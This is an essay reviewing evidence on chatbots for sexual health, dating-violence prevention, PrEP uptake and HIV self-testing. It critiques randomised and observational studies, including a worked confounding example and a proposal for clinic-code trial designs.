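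Self-reporting could bias the result either way. Women who played the game, which taught them to recognise abuse, scored higher on recognising it than women who got only information about sex (15.5 against 14.8 on a scale from 6 to 18). Better recognition should make women report more violence, so the real reduction could be larger than the reported one. But a woman who has learned what a healthy relationship looks like might be ashamed to admit that hers isn't one, which would make the real reduction smaller. The story group's results count somewhat against shame as an explanation, because those women's attitudes improved too, yet they reported as much violence as the control group.

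The trial is promising evidence that even a scripted chatbot can make some relationships safer, but it should be repeated with far better follow-up before a government relies on its results.

The trial also provides rare randomised evidence about seeking help, which counts against the claim that chatbots lead people to care. Women could ask to chat with a trained counsellor, and 631 did. More than 17% of women in the control and sex information groups were interested in counselling, compared with 8.4% in the story group and 6.9% in the game group. Women in the first two groups were also more than twice as likely to use it.

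The relationship chatbots may have given women enough support that fewer wanted a counsellor, or women in the other groups may have asked for one because they had been offered little else. Depressive symptoms didn't differ measurably between the groups, so there is no sign that less counselling harmed the women. If the game did reduce violence, counting only contacts with professionals would have made it look harmful when it wasn't.

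### Why chatbot users were three times as likely to start PrEP

In support of tools like Aimee, Think Global Health cites a figure from *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence* (Narayan, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026), which studied 155,217 patients of a US chain of sexual health clinics. The clinics' messaging system included a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, which answered questions about PrEP and reminded patients of appointments. Of the 36,394 patients who used it, 19.3% started PrEP, compared with 6.1% of the 118,823 who didn't.

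Nobody assigned patients to use the chatbot, so the ratio could arise even if the chatbot had no effect. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients already want PrEP when they come to the clinic, that 90 of those 100 start it, and that nobody else does. Half of the patients who want PrEP read the chatbot's messages because they care about the subject, but only 20% of the other 900 do.

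| | Wanted PrEP | Did not want PrEP | Started PrEP | Share who started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot | 50 | 180 | 45 | 19.6% |
| Did not use it | 50 | 720 | 45 | 5.8% |

Users are 3.3 times as likely to start PrEP, although the chatbot changed nobody's mind. The real ratio was 3.15.

The definition of a user makes this worse. Narayan and colleagues counted anyone who had read or sent at least one message, and the chatbot sent some messages because a patient was starting PrEP. A man could decide on PrEP with his doctor, get the prescription, and only then become a "user" by opening the message this triggered, so the chatbot could not have influenced his decision.

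The two groups were similar in age, gender, race and region, but none of these shows who wanted PrEP. The researchers made no statistical adjustments. They acknowledge that users were probably more motivated and that the study shows only an association, although they wrote in the title that AI "improves" PrEP initiation.

The chatbot may still have helped. Among patients who started PrEP, about 1.8 times as many users as non-users came back for a further prescription. Narayan and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of PrEPmate, a two-way text-message service for young men in Chicago, in which 86% of those with the service kept up their visits, compared with 71% of those without it, a ratio of 1.2. The patients and services differ, but that is a more realistic effect to expect from a messaging service than a threefold increase.

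The clinics could have learned more by switching on the chatbot for a random half of patients first. Everyone with an account got access automatically, so this would have taken little extra work.

The patients also discussed condomless sex, sexual assault and their sexual orientation with the chatbot. In 15 cases, the software detected signs of severe distress and alerted a member of staff. These conversations show that some people will raise such subjects with a chatbot, but not whether they would have told the clinic's staff.

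### A chatbot in place of an HIV counsellor

*Chatbot-Delivered Real-Time Support to Improve HIV Self-Testing Rates* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot as a replacement for a human counsellor. The trial randomly assigned 531 men in Hong Kong who have sex with men to one of two services, both of which offered free HIV self-test kits. In one, a trained counsellor guided the man through the test by live chat or video call. In the other, a WhatsApp chatbot gave the instructions and counselling, although staff of a community organisation were available to help.

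| Result within six months | Chatbot | Human counsellor |
|---|---|---|
| Tested themselves for HIV | 81.2% | 85.7% |
| Tested themselves and received counselling | 74% | 54% |

A panel that included health officials and community organisations had decided in advance that the chatbot would be good enough if it reduced testing by less than 10 percentage points. It narrowly passed, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.8 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The chatbot may therefore lead to somewhat less testing, but more men got counselling with their test, likely in part because they didn't need an appointment.

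Both services probably did far better than encouragement alone. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which 87.9% of men tested themselves when they could get a kit and a human counsellor, compared with 2.3% of men who saw only general advice to get tested. These figures count only self-tests, so some men in the advice group may have gone to a clinic instead. Even so, getting a free kit by post may matter more than who explains how to use it.

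This is good evidence that a chatbot can take over much of a counsellor's work for this group. It is weaker evidence for a South African village, because Hong Kong is rich, 84% of the men had been to college or university, and nearly half had tested for HIV in the previous six months. The trial's main outcomes also didn't include whether men with a positive result started treatment, which is the most important outcome for them.

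### Language-model chatbots in poorer countries

The nearest thing to a trial of a language-model chatbot in a poorer country is an A/B test that the non-profit Girl Effect ran on Big Sis, its chatbot for young South Africans (*Building with GenAI*, 2025). Some users who asked Big Sis a question got an answer written by GPT-4o. The others got the older version, which offered a list of topics that might contain the answer. About 4,000 people used the GPT-4o version between December 2024 and January 2025.

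People who got a direct answer were more satisfied (86.2% against 80.3%) and more likely to come back (59.5% against 53.2%). Girl Effect also reports that they were 12.68% more likely to "express intention to access offline services", but it measured this by whether they opened the chatbot's information about services. Someone might do that out of curiosity, or to find a clinic for a friend. *AI and ML*, a page on Girl Effect's website, more accurately says they were more likely to access information about health services.

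Both groups used Big Sis, so the test isolates the benefit of a language model better than most studies do. It shows that people prefer an answer over a list of topics, but not that more of them visited a clinic.

There are good reasons not to assume that chatbots on taboo subjects change behaviour. Angrist, Bortsie and colleagues, in *Empowering girls*, note that earlier phone programmes for women and girls in developing countries often had limited or negative effects. Those programmes used text messages or recorded voices. A language model may do better because it can respond to a woman's own problem. In mental health, Uzoma and colleagues report that chatbots can reduce distress among young people but rarely do better than traditional approaches.

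More evidence should come from the Myna Bolo trials in India and from *Evaluating the SafeSigns Chatbot to reduce adolescent dating violence* (2026), a project listed by South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council. The South African project involves girls aged 15 to 18 in Gqeberha and also covers the use of sexual health services.

Such trials should be able to recruit enough people, as the ChattyCuz team recruited its 19,643 women in 31 days. It is much harder to learn who later went to a clinic, because many people use these chatbots so they don't have to give their names, and most stop answering questions within weeks.

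Researchers could use codes like those from Côte d'Ivoire, sending every woman in a trial a code for a free clinic visit but giving only a random half of them the chatbot. The clinics would record which codes women used, so the researchers wouldn't need names or survey replies. If 4% of women used the code without the chatbot and 5% with it, a trial with about 6,700 women in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
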